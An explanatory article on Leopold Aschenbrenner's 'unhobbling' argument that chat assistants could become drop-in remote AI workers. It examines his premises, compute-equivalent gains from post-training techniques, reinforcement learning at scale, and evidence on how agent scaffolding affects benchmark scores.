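# Unhobbling: the argument that chat assistants can be turned into drop-in AI workers

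## The argument and the terms it uses

"Unhobbling" is Leopold Aschenbrenner's word for removing a limit that keeps an AI model from using abilities it already has. (A hobble is a strap around a horse's legs that lets it walk but not run.) Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, introduced the word in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that chat assistants already had much of the ability needed for office work, but that a few fixable limits kept them from applying it. He wrote that removing those limits would turn a chatbot into something like a remote employee by the end of 2027.

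Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that, by his own account, OpenAI dismissed him that spring. When the essay came out, he was raising money for an investment fund based on its thesis, which *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) gives as one reason to read the essay warily. He did have a financial interest in the thesis, but readers can check each step of the argument without trusting him.

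### What a chat assistant was in mid-2024

Developers made chat assistants in two stages, pretraining and post-training. John Schulman, who ran post-training at OpenAI, described both in a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*.

In pretraining, a neural network learns from an enormous amount of web text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each position, the network gives a probability to every token that could follow, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that did follow. Over the whole text, this means increasing the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. This formula does not reward helpfulness. The resulting network, called the base model, can continue nearly any kind of text in the manner of nearly any kind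 of writer. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, because web pages do both.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Developers use it to narrow the model's behaviour to that of an assistant that answers questions and does tasks, and they optimise for replies that people like and find useful. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Post-training can change a behaviour with surprisingly little data. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi, though they had no means of doing either. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining what it couldn't do were enough to correct this, and that the correction carried over to abilities the examples never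 mentioned.

Tokens also measure a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has added, and the reply it is writing. Aschenbrenner gives context windows of about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3, 32,000 for GPT-4 at its release and more than a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (May 2024), which announced the company's new flagship model, includes a seventeen-word English greeting that comes to 24 tokens. At that rate, a million tokens is about 700,000 words, or several long novels.

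OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* that over a hundred million people used ChatGPT each week. Even the free version could now consult the web, analyse data, and discuss photos and uploaded files. But the model only replied to each message, then did nothing until the person sent another. It also tended to fail at longer tasks. Schulman said that most of the training data covered single steps, and that a model that went wrong partway through a task might get stuck. Patel estimated that models could work coherently for about five minutes.

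### Three drivers of progress

Aschenbrenner makes his forecast by counting orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. He starts with compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, which had been growing by about half an OOM a year, or roughly threefold. To this he adds algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better training methods reach the same performance with less computation. He estimates that this adds another half an OOM a year. Since a tenfold gain in efficiency improves a model about as much as ten times the hardware, he combines the two into one quantity, "effective compute".

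The trends alone give four OOMs over four years. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 is about five (a factor of 100,000), within a range of three to six. Algorithms would supply two of the five, so hardware would have to supply three, one more than its trend gives. He calls that plausible rather than likely. To gauge what five OOMs would bring, he uses the step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which took a similar scale-up and which he compares to a preschooler growing into a smart high-schooler.

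The remaining driver is unhobbling. Unlike gains in algorithmic efficiency, which produce a better base model, unhobbling leaves the base model more or less as it is but lets people get more out of it, often for a fraction of the cost of pretraining. He gives the example of having to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes into your head. You would do badly, however talented you were, yet until a couple of years earlier this was how people had language models do maths. With "chain-of-thought" prompting, the models wrote out intermediate steps and did far better with the same underlying network. He counts RLHF, longer context windows and tools such as a web browser as gains of the same sort. He admits that unhobbling is the hardest of the three drivers to quantify, but judges it at least roughly as large as the others, citing among other evidence a survey by the research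 group Epoch AI that found typical gains equal to 5 to 30 times more compute.

Scaffolding, the earlier gain that matters most for what follows, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages what goes into its context window and decides when to call it again. Many people now call it a harness. A simple scaffold might prompt a model for a plan, then for several possible solutions, and then for a critique of each. A more ambitious one runs the model in a loop in which it takes an action, receives the result and selects its next action. A model running in such a loop is an agent. Aschenbrenner's example of an agent was Devin, an early attempt at an automated software engineer, though he said he didn't know how well it worked in practice.

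### The remaining limits, and how he proposed to lift them

By Aschenbrenner's count, five limits still held back the assistants of June 2024:

- They had no long-term memory.
- They couldn't use a computer, apart from a few tools.
- They mostly didn't think before they answered, so that asking for an essay was like asking a person to hand in a stream of consciousness.
- They could manage only short exchanges, where a colleague could go off for a day or a week, look into a problem, consult people and come back with a report.
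- They knew next to nothing about the user's company or work.

The item about memory needs a small correction, because ChatGPT already had a feature called Memory by then. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces new free model GPT-4o and ChatGPT for desktop*, it stored information that users wanted it to keep about themselves and their preferences. This falls short of what an employee remembers after a month in a job, which is the kind of memory the argument requires.

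He then names three ingredients that would turn the chatbot into a coworker. The first is onboarding, which deals with its lack of memory and of knowledge about the company. GPT-4, he says, is like a clever new hire who walked in five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents, seen the message history or met the team. That hire isn't much use yet, but is quite useful a month later. He suggests that a very long context window might let an employer onboard the model like a new colleague, by giving it all that background.

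Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Aschenbrenner proposes using more of it to address the lack of thinking and the short exchanges. GPT-4 could effectively use a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought. Using millions would be equivalent to months of thought, but models went wrong long before that point. He thinks training could solve this by teaching them a few more skills, chiefly planning and noticing and correcting mistakes. He describes this as adding an outer loop of deliberate thought to the quick, automatic responses that models already produce, a bit like a driver on autopilot who starts concentrating at a confusing junction.

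Computer use means that the model operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Aschenbrenner considered this the most straightforward of the three. He compared ChatGPT to a human in a sealed box whom you could text. He expected that models able to process images as well as text would soon gain general use of a computer all at once, without developers having to connect tools one by one, and would join video calls, send email, read shared documents and work in whatever programs the firm already had. Schulman similarly expected that models would be able to use websites designed for people once their vision improved somewhat.

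All three extend scaffolding, which already gave the model some tools, some context and a loop to run in. The proposal is to expand each of these until the model can do a whole job.

### The drop-in remote worker and the five premises

Aschenbrenner calls the result a drop-in remote worker. He describes an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new hire, messages colleagues on Slack, the workplace chat program, and uses the company's software. Given a big project, it independently does the equivalent of weeks of human work to finish it. "Drop-in" is the demanding part of the term, because it means a firm should be able to hire the system, brief it and hand it projects with little change to how the firm works. A program that does some of an employee's tasks very well, while the employee checks the output and does the rest, doesn't meet the definition, even if it's worth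 a lot of money.

Aschenbrenner doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs five:

1. Models already hold much of the ability that remote office work needs.
2. A short list of known limits holds that ability back.
3. Developers can lift these limits without a research breakthrough.
4. Lifting them together yields a drop-in worker.
5. Such a worker needs little reorganisation by the employer.

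Premise 1 is that GPT-4 had the raw intelligence for what Aschenbrenner calls "a decent chunk of many people's jobs". *Situational Awareness* supports this largely with exam results, from high-school tests to graduate-level science questions. Kannegieter replies that exams are a poor guide because models and people have such different strengths. Few high-schoolers could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but you can trust nearly all of them not to invent court cases for a legal brief. This objection seems right, and it would remain so however high the exam scores went. Kannegieter also says that language models can't reason at all, which has become much harder to maintain. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, Dubach reports a rise from about 60 per cent when Aschenbrenner wrote to 94.3 per cent for the best model Dubach lists in May 2026. But the later models had more training,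 so their scores can't establish how much unused ability GPT-4 had.

The worry about premise 2 is that the list of limits may be incomplete. Patel pressed Schulman on what would still be missing if a model could stay coherent over long projects. Schulman mentioned taste and the handling of ambiguity, and said that models also struggled to think hard or to pay attention to what people asked of them. He didn't expect one fix to solve everything, and he conceded that he couldn't say exactly which weaknesses would stop a model from being a fully functional colleague. His answer is awkward for both sides, because the person in charge of post-training at OpenAI had neither a decisive objection to the picture of an AI colleague nor a complete list of repairs. Reliability is the most obvious candidate for a limit missing from the list. Kannegieter points out that Aschenbrenner mentions hallucination,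 the tendency of models to make things up, only once in 165 pages.

Premise 3 depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Aschenbrenner writes that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach planning and error correction. But in a footnote to the same passage, he says that the skill of working over long stretches will require "a new kind of training", because the internet has hardly any records of a person's complete train of thought over a month's work. He was even more cautious in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, where he told Patel on the day the essay came out that this step wouldn't be trivial, that there were many details to get right, and that it might take anywhere from six months to three years. The premise is therefore best read as a claim that existing ideas would be enough, given a lot of work.

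Premise 4 requires more than each ingredient working on its own. The ingredients depend on each other, as Aschenbrenner notes. A model that can operate any program gains little from that ability if it loses track of its task after ten minutes. Kannegieter objects that access to tools doesn't improve a model's judgement about which tool to use, when to use it or which results to believe. Defenders of the argument would answer that training on long tasks teaches that judgement too. Whether it does is an empirical question, and most of the disagreement probably depends on the answer.

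Premise 5 is about employers. Using the models of 2024 required a lot of what Aschenbrenner calls "schlep", the tedious work of rebuilding a firm's workflows around a new tool. He expects a drop-in worker to spare firms most of it, because they already know how to take on remote staff, so he expects its economic value to arrive rather suddenly. This premise could fail even if the other four hold, in which case very capable AI workers would be available but firms would still have to reorganise before using them.

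### A strong version, a weak version and a date

People who argue about unhobbling often have different claims in mind. The strong version is that a 2024 base model of roughly GPT-4's level would become a remote worker, or something close to one, if everything around it were fixed. Aschenbrenner leans this way when he writes that the project will probably need "somewhat better base models than GPT-4", but that they may not have to be much better. The weak version is that ordinary scaling and unhobbling will together be enough. Aschenbrenner was closer to this version when he told Patel that by 2027 or 2028 scaling alone would deliver another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with the unhobbling gains on top. He also allowed for a route to agents that relied mainly on scaling, with larger models making fewer errors until they could be left alone with long tasks.

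The weak and strong versions of the argument need different evidence. Developers kept training better base models after June 2024 while they worked on the limits, so a capable agent in 2026 or 2027 would confirm the weak version's prediction but do little to establish the strong version. Testing the strong version would require giving a GPT-4-level model every later improvement in tools, context and training for long tasks, and seeing how far it got. The weak version is safer but less surprising, because it leaves open how much of the progress comes from unhobbling.

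Aschenbrenner hedges the forecast as a whole. He says that the error bars are large, that developers could run out of training data, and that the trends he extrapolates could break. Unhobbling might also not go as far as he hopes, which would leave the world with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". Kannegieter complains that the essay puts such caveats behind much firmer headline claims, and it does state flatly that AGI (artificial general intelligence) is on course for 2027. Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends', or the work of an AI researcher. The essay's deadline is the end of 2027, though his remarks to Patel would extend it into 2028.

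## Latent ability: when a gain unlocks and when it builds something new

Unhobbling assumes that the base model already has the ability. If a developer rewords a prompt and the model's answer goes from wrong to right, the model could evidently do the task all along. If the developer spends months training the model on thousands of new problems, the model may have learned something it couldn't do before. Aschenbrenner's first premise, that models already had much of the ability that office work needs, depends on gains like those from rewording a prompt. His third premise, that developers can remove the remaining limits without a research breakthrough, is harder to defend the more a model must newly learn to do the job.

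### Measuring a gain in training compute

The techniques that Aschenbrenner groups together are hard to compare because they improve such different things. Ten points on a maths exam may be worth more or less than ten points on a general knowledge quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares the techniques by converting each improvement into training compute. Aschenbrenner took his figure of 5 to 30 times from this survey.

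Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and the new technique raises its score to p\*. If a model of the same family would need an estimated training compute of C′ to reach p\* without the technique, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Cobbe and colleagues gave mathematical word problems to two versions of GPT-3. The smaller version had about 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the larger had 175 billion. The smaller model wrote 100 solutions to each of 7,500 practice problems. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of it (trained it further on this small set of data) to predict which solutions were correct. They called this copy a verifier. For each new problem, the smaller model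 wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. This combination beat the larger model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to answer directly. Both versions of GPT-3 had learned from 300 billion tokens, so the compute used to train each was proportional to its size. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger one took about 26 times as much, so the verifier's gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

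The extra training took little compute. At about 200 tokens per solution, the verifier learned from 7,500 × 100 × 200 = 150 million tokens, or 0.05 per cent of 300 billion. Each answer then took about 200 times as much compute as writing a single solution, because the system had to write 100 solutions and rate them all. The small model had already written every correct answer the verifier picked, so this is a very clear case of latent ability.

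Davidson and colleagues sort the techniques into five types. The table gives an example of each.

| Type of technique | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off training cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: teaching the model to use outside software | WebGPT, which uses a web browser | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting: changing the text the model receives | Chain of thought | over 9 | none | about 10 times |
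| Scaffolding: programs that direct the model's steps | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice: picking the best of several answers | The maths verifier | over 26 | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
| Data: better material for fine-tuning | Orca, a small model trained on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |

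Most of the surveyed gains were above 5 and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. On Aschenbrenner's scale, a gain of 5 is 0.7 OOMs and a gain of 20 is 1.3. He expects hardware and algorithms together to add about one OOM a year, so a single technique with a gain in that range would equal roughly eight to sixteen months of that progress on the tests where it helps.

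These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other people's papers, and those researchers had reason to choose tests on which their technique did well. A huge ratio can also mean that extra training compute does little for that test. Their formula gave a gain of 1,200,000 on one maths benchmark for a model that was fine-tuned on carefully cleaned science and maths text and then submitted its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausibly high. Eli and Joel later used the same measure in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, and warned that their work contained a lot of guesswork.

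Two other limits affect Aschenbrenner's counting. Davidson and colleagues suspect that gains shrink when developers stack several techniques on the same task, so multiplying the gains together would probably overstate the total. The ratio also can't be calculated for much of what agents do. A bare language model can't run code or open a web page, however much compute went into training it, so there is no C′ to estimate. The measure therefore doesn't work for the step from chatbot to agent, which is what the unhobbling argument is about.

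### What the early evidence measured

*Situational Awareness* also relies on two well-known experiments. In the older one, InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI used human feedback to train models to follow instructions. Aschenbrenner reports that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a base model more than 100 times larger.

But Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to produce answers that people prefer, so a preference test was bound to show it at its best. They add that on many standard language tests it did little or no better than GPT-3. On three of them the gain was large, and a version with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The procedure used about 0.3 per cent as much compute as pretraining. This is good evidence that a small amount of extra training can make a model far more useful to ordinary people,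 but much weaker evidence that the base model had the latent skills of an office worker.

The other experiment, from METR's *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024), is closer to office work. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and it wanted to know how much more capable a model might become if someone put more effort into improving the model after its evaluation. It tested ten agents on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs, research questions and a small machine-learning experiment. Six agents were built on versions of GPT-4 that shared one base model, and four on GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model, which would have confused the comparison.

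Aschenbrenner summarises the result as a rise from 5 per cent with the base model, to 20 per cent with GPT-4 as OpenAI released it, to nearly 40 per cent with better post-training, tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding contributed less than this suggests. With the same simple agent program, the success rate rose from 5 per cent for the base model to 30 per cent for OpenAI's June 2023 version. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step and take the one rated highest by a model trained on 8,947 human ratings. These changes raised the rate to 38 per cent, but the eight-point gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's training therefore accounted for 25 of the 33 points, about as much as METR's best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo.

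METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for the work. Its figures for the improvement may be too low, since it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried. They may also be too high, since the researchers spent only a day or two on prompting the base model and chose some groups of tasks because a similar agent had completed at least one task in each.

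That 5 per cent is therefore partly a measure of how awkward base models are to use, which is what Aschenbrenner means by a hobble. But METR could test only the finished models, so it couldn't tell whether OpenAI's post-training had released skills that GPT-4 already had or taught it new ones. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-4's improvement after its release, when its score on a set of competition maths problems rose from about 50 to 72 per cent. Schulman, whom Aschenbrenner cites, credited post-training.

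### Telling unlocking from teaching

A base model has a latent ability only if it can produce the right answer in a reasonable number of tries. A language model gives some probability to every possible next token, so with enough tries it could in principle produce any text. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in 100, and a verifier may find the correct answer. The chance falls to about 0.01 per cent if the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, and for practical purposes it can't solve the problem.

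Three tests help identify gains that come from unlocking an existing ability. Any training should use little compute compared with pretraining, because brief training has less room to teach something new. The base model should stay the same, since a better one could otherwise explain the gain. The gain should also extend to tasks the developer didn't train for, because improvement only on the practised tasks suggests that the training taught new skills. None of these tests is conclusive, since a small amount of data can sometimes teach a narrow new skill.

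Chain-of-thought prompting meets all three. It needs no training, only a few worked examples in the prompt, so it can't teach the network anything lasting. On two sets of maths problems, it improved a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model more than enlarging the model to 540 billion parameters did, a gain of about 9. It also helped, unevenly, with some tests of common sense and symbol manipulation. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models and think the PaLM figures are too high, because Google trained the largest PaLM on too little data for its size.

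A browser is a less clear case of unlocking. To make WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues recorded about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them using only around 0.01 per cent of its pretraining compute. But gains from tools vary a lot between tasks. Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, matched models with 20 times its training compute on facts, arithmetic and dates. It got no better at translation, even though one of the tools was a translator. A browser also supplies information that was never in the network, so it would be more accurate to say that developers equipped the model than that they unlocked it. This slightly weakens Premise 1, because a model's score with a browser overstates what it knew without one. It doesn't affect Aschenbrenner's conclusion, since human employees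 have browsers too.

### Reinforcement learning on a large scale

The hardest case is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method behind OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Aschenbrenner thought "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might be enough, but developers have since used a great deal.

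OpenAI seems to have come close to keeping the base model the same. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) says that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base model, so that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. This account comes from industry analysts, not OpenAI. They also say that developers save records of reinforcement learning runs and use them in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. A base model that goes through more mid-training is no longer quite the same model.

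Even so, this may be the closest anyone has come to testing the strong version of Aschenbrenner's argument, which relies on a base model of roughly GPT-4's level. If Kourabi and Patel are right, a base model from 2024 could be made much more capable. But the gains came from a large programme of further training, which is more than the word "unhobbling" suggests.

The size of that programme is hard to establish because most of the available figures are analysts' estimates. Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably under 5 per cent of its pretraining compute, and the Chinese developer Qwen's was about 5 per cent. Kourabi and Patel consider Google's share small compared with those of other laboratories, even after it rose for Gemini 3. Even 5 per cent is well above the figure of under 1 per cent that Davidson and colleagues found typical in 2023.

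Laboratories also have to buy or build the tasks, because the internet doesn't supply them ready-made. A training environment is software in which the model can attempt a task and have the result scored by a program or a person's marking scheme. For programming, developers can take tasks from old projects. SWE-rebench, a public collection, began with 450,000 past code changes and kept 21,336 tasks that met its conditions, including that at least one automated test failed before the change and passed after it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

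Training models for office work takes more construction. Suppliers copy commercial websites for models to practise on, at about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Five hundred would cost $10 million, a fifth of the roughly $50 million that Davidson and colleagues give for the compute to train GPT-4. Others build imitations of Slack, Gmail or Salesforce, while doctors, lawyers and accountants write the tasks and marking schemes. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments, and they believe that Surge, which supplies expert contractors, has annual revenue close to $1 billion. Surge has several customers and does other work too, so its revenue doesn't measure what laboratories spend on reinforcement learning. These estimates date from January 2026 and mainly describe 2025, but they show that the work was no longer cheap, as chain-of-thought prompting had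 been.

It is less clear whether the gains carry over to tasks a model hasn't practised. *AI in 2025*, the editorial to a yearly review of AI safety research, says that after two years of trying, it remained uncertain whether training on checkable tasks improves performance on tasks that can't be checked automatically. It cites xAI's Grok 4, a major trial of this kind of training, which had excellent benchmark scores but, in the author's opinion, the most uneven abilities of any model. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports a view that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need little original thought. This has at least two possible explanations: the work itself may be easier for agents because it is precisely specified, or AI companies may already train on similar tasks, which would be a sign that the ability was taught. The post's analysis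 couldn't reduce the pattern to simple, measurable properties of the tasks.

Under what *AI in 2025* calls a deflationary theory of RLVR, pretraining sets a ceiling, and reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to find on its first try what it could already find in many. If that is right, even very expensive reinforcement learning only unlocks existing ability. The theory gets some support from an estimate, cited in the editorial, that a model learns between a thousand and a million times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from fine-tuning on examples. So little information seems better suited to selecting among existing skills than to creating them. But selection repeated over many rounds can also create new abilities. A model that has become reliable at each step of a task can attempt longer tasks that it would almost never have finished before. Large-scale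 reinforcement learning probably does some unlocking and some building, so it fits poorly in a category that was supposed to contain quick fixes.

### Does "a new kind of training" sink premise 3?

Aschenbrenner's footnote about "a new kind of training" for long projects counts against premise 1, at least for long tasks. If the skill these projects require is largely missing from the pretraining data, there is little reason to expect it in the base model, and developers would have to build it.

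Premise 3 holds up better, since training can be new in kind without needing a breakthrough. Reinforcement learning was an old method in 2024, and much of the work that followed was making tasks, checking results and paying for compute. But the essay is inconsistent on this point. When discussing the shortage of training data, Aschenbrenner describes AlphaGo, the program that first imitated human experts at the board game Go and then surpassed them by playing millions of games against itself. He calls finding the equivalent of that second stage for language models "a key research problem". A few pages later, he says that a small amount of reinforcement learning, a closely related method, may be all that an agent needs. The results of 2025 fit a middle position, in which known ideas worked but at a larger scale and cost than his phrase "a small amount" suggests.

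### How much progress came after pretraining

No single percentage covers the whole period since GPT-4. Kourabi and Patel's account suggests that nearly all of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4o and the GPT-5 series came without larger pretraining runs. They say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google also gained significantly from larger runs. *AI in 2025* estimates that an extra dollar spent on post-training that year did about 30 times as much as one spent on pretraining, and says that smaller models with better post-training outperformed the products of the largest pretraining runs. It attributes this mainly to the cost and hardware demands of serving very large models, not to pretraining having stopped working. The balance could therefore shift back toward pretraining.

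One estimate in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* is that latent ability has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning has already drawn out much of what was easy to reach. Messy tasks with results that are hard to check may be an exception. As a rough upper limit for these tasks, the same passage suggests assuming that better methods could make a model as good at messy work as it already is at the kinds of task it trained on. Much office work is messy in this sense, so Aschenbrenner could be right about premise 1, but an upper limit doesn't show that models have that much latent ability.

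### Can the claim be wrong?

Some critics object that "unhobbling" can explain away any failure. When GPT-4 fails at something that Aschenbrenner's smart high-schooler would find easy, he can answer that the intelligence is there but hobbled, which weakens his claim about what the model is to one about what it could be. The critics also complain that he adds measurable quantities, such as computing operations, to gains that nobody has measured on the same scale. They also find the category too broad, since longer context windows and better post-training change the model. Some think that having to train models in one skill after another shows that they can't learn for themselves.

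The complaint about measurement is fair. Compute-equivalent gain is an honest attempt at a common unit, but it isn't yet reliable enough to support a forecast. The objection that the claim can't be disproved is weaker, because Aschenbrenner named the limits on models in advance. A researcher can keep a base model fixed, remove one limit and see whether performance improves, as METR did with tools and scaffolding. That trial could have counted against his claim, and to some extent it did, since considerable effort produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

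The defence works only if no new hobbles are added to the list. If a model gets a long memory, a computer and hours to think, and still can't do the job, anyone who then names a sixth hobble has given up premise 2, because the original list was incomplete. Testing the changes separately also can't settle premise 4, which is about all of them working together. Premise 1 is the hardest to define, because "raw intelligence" has no agreed test, but a limit on further training would make it precise. For instance, GPT-4 could be said to have had a latent ability to do a task if further training using no more than 1 per cent of its pretraining compute would make it reliable at that task. People could test this by experiment, though they might disagree about the percentage.

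## Scaffolding: the software around the model

Many researchers have since run tests like METR's, keeping the model fixed and changing its scaffolding, or harness. Aschenbrenner's other proposals depend on this software, because a language model by itself can only write text and keeps nothing from one call to the next.

### One agent loop, step by step

Suppose a manager asks an agent to find the customers who haven't paid their March invoices and draft a reminder to each one.

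1. The harness assembles the context. It combines the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and a description of each tool, such as one that reads files, one that searches the company's contacts and one that saves an email draft.
2. The model reads all this and writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here it names the file reader and the March spreadsheet.
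3. The harness checks that the agent has permission to read the file, opens it and adds the contents to the context.
4. The harness calls the model again with everything so far. The model finds two unpaid invoices and writes a call to look up the first customer's address. If the search fails, the harness returns the error message, and the model may search old emails instead. An ordinary script could do that only if a programmer had foreseen the problem.
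5. The loop repeats until the model writes a reply with no tool call in it, such as a note that two drafts are ready. The harness can also end the loop because the agent has reached a limit on steps, time or cost, or pause it because the next action needs the manager's approval.

Since the model keeps nothing between calls, the harness has to send the history with each one. If the first context has c tokens and each step adds k more, the model reads nc + kn(n − 1)/2 tokens over n steps. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more per step, a 50-step task ends with a context of 51,000 tokens, but the model reads about 1.3 million in total. Providers can lower the bill by reusing some of the computation for repeated text, but a long enough task will still fill any context window.

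Developers extend this basic loop in several ways. For planning, the harness first prompts the model for a list of steps and keeps the list in its context, so that the model is still working on the request after forty actions. For critique, the harness sends the draft and the original request to a second model, or to a fresh copy of the same one, and asks it to find mistakes. A fresh copy hasn't read the first one's long working history, so it may catch a wrong customer name that the first copy keeps repeating. With parallel agents, one model divides the work among several copies, each with its own context window, and combines their reports. This works much better for 400 separate invoices than for a contract in which every clause affects the next.

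Context management means choosing what stays in the model's input once the history is too long. Truncation drops the oldest messages, while compaction replaces them with a summary. The harness can also keep or discard the private reasoning that the model wrote before each action. Context management produced the most striking harness result of 2026.

### What scaffolding added in 2024

*Situational Awareness* supports its case for scaffolding with two coding benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with simple scaffolding beat GPT-4 without any. On SWE-bench, a set of real software-engineering tasks, GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent alone and a claimed 14 to 23 per cent with the scaffolding of Devin, an early software agent.

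Both tests suit an agent, because it can run its code, see what fails and try again. Much of the SWE-bench gain probably came just from letting the model look around the project and run the tests. A bare model had to write the fix in one go without doing either. A human programmer would do badly under those conditions too, so this is a fair example of a hobble. But the improvement looks larger than it was because the starting score was tiny, and even the best score left more than three-quarters of the tasks unsolved.

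### How the loop moved into training

In 2024, developers building an agent usually had to use prompts to guide a chat model through the loop. AI companies have since trained their models to work in such loops. OpenAI explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its models learn to reason privately before each reply or tool call. That reasoning stays in the conversation history, which the system summarises when it grows too long. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run the models this way.

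General-purpose products now come with the loop built in. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this for programming, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork extends the approach to office files. A firm that might once have commissioned its own scaffold can start with one of these products, add instructions and connect it to the firm's data.

Coding scores suggest that the choice of scaffold mattered less as models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects reported scores for several models in different scaffolds. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 33.6 to 53.6, but those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6. A deliberately minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, came within a point of the best Opus result. These figures come from different teams, the Opus range combines two models,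 and scores near the top have less room to vary. Still, the lowest Opus score was almost 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's highest.

Removing scaffolding sometimes helps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two, while keeping the same model, raised its success rate from 80 to 100 per cent.

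A model can quickly overtake an elaborate scaffold, as happened on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported that the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6 per cent, while a custom program that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers reached 54 per cent. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize gives models no agent harness on this test. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the gain came from learning to refine answers and how much from other training. But ARC Prize expects the best harness ideas to become part of models, as chain-of-thought prompting did, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

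### The same model in different harnesses

Studies that change the scaffold while holding the model fixed have found effects ranging from very large to almost none. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another separated planning from execution, and a third used a planner, an actor and a rater. Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by as much as 28 percentage points on the harder questions. Before the tests, Starace registered a prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the structured designs, perhaps because it was better at using a plan.

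Some gaps between harnesses are even larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites results from HAL, an agent leaderboard, on a small version of SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of the tasks with SWE-agent, a coding harness, and 34 per cent with HAL's generalist harness. GPT-5 solved 46 and 12 per cent respectively.

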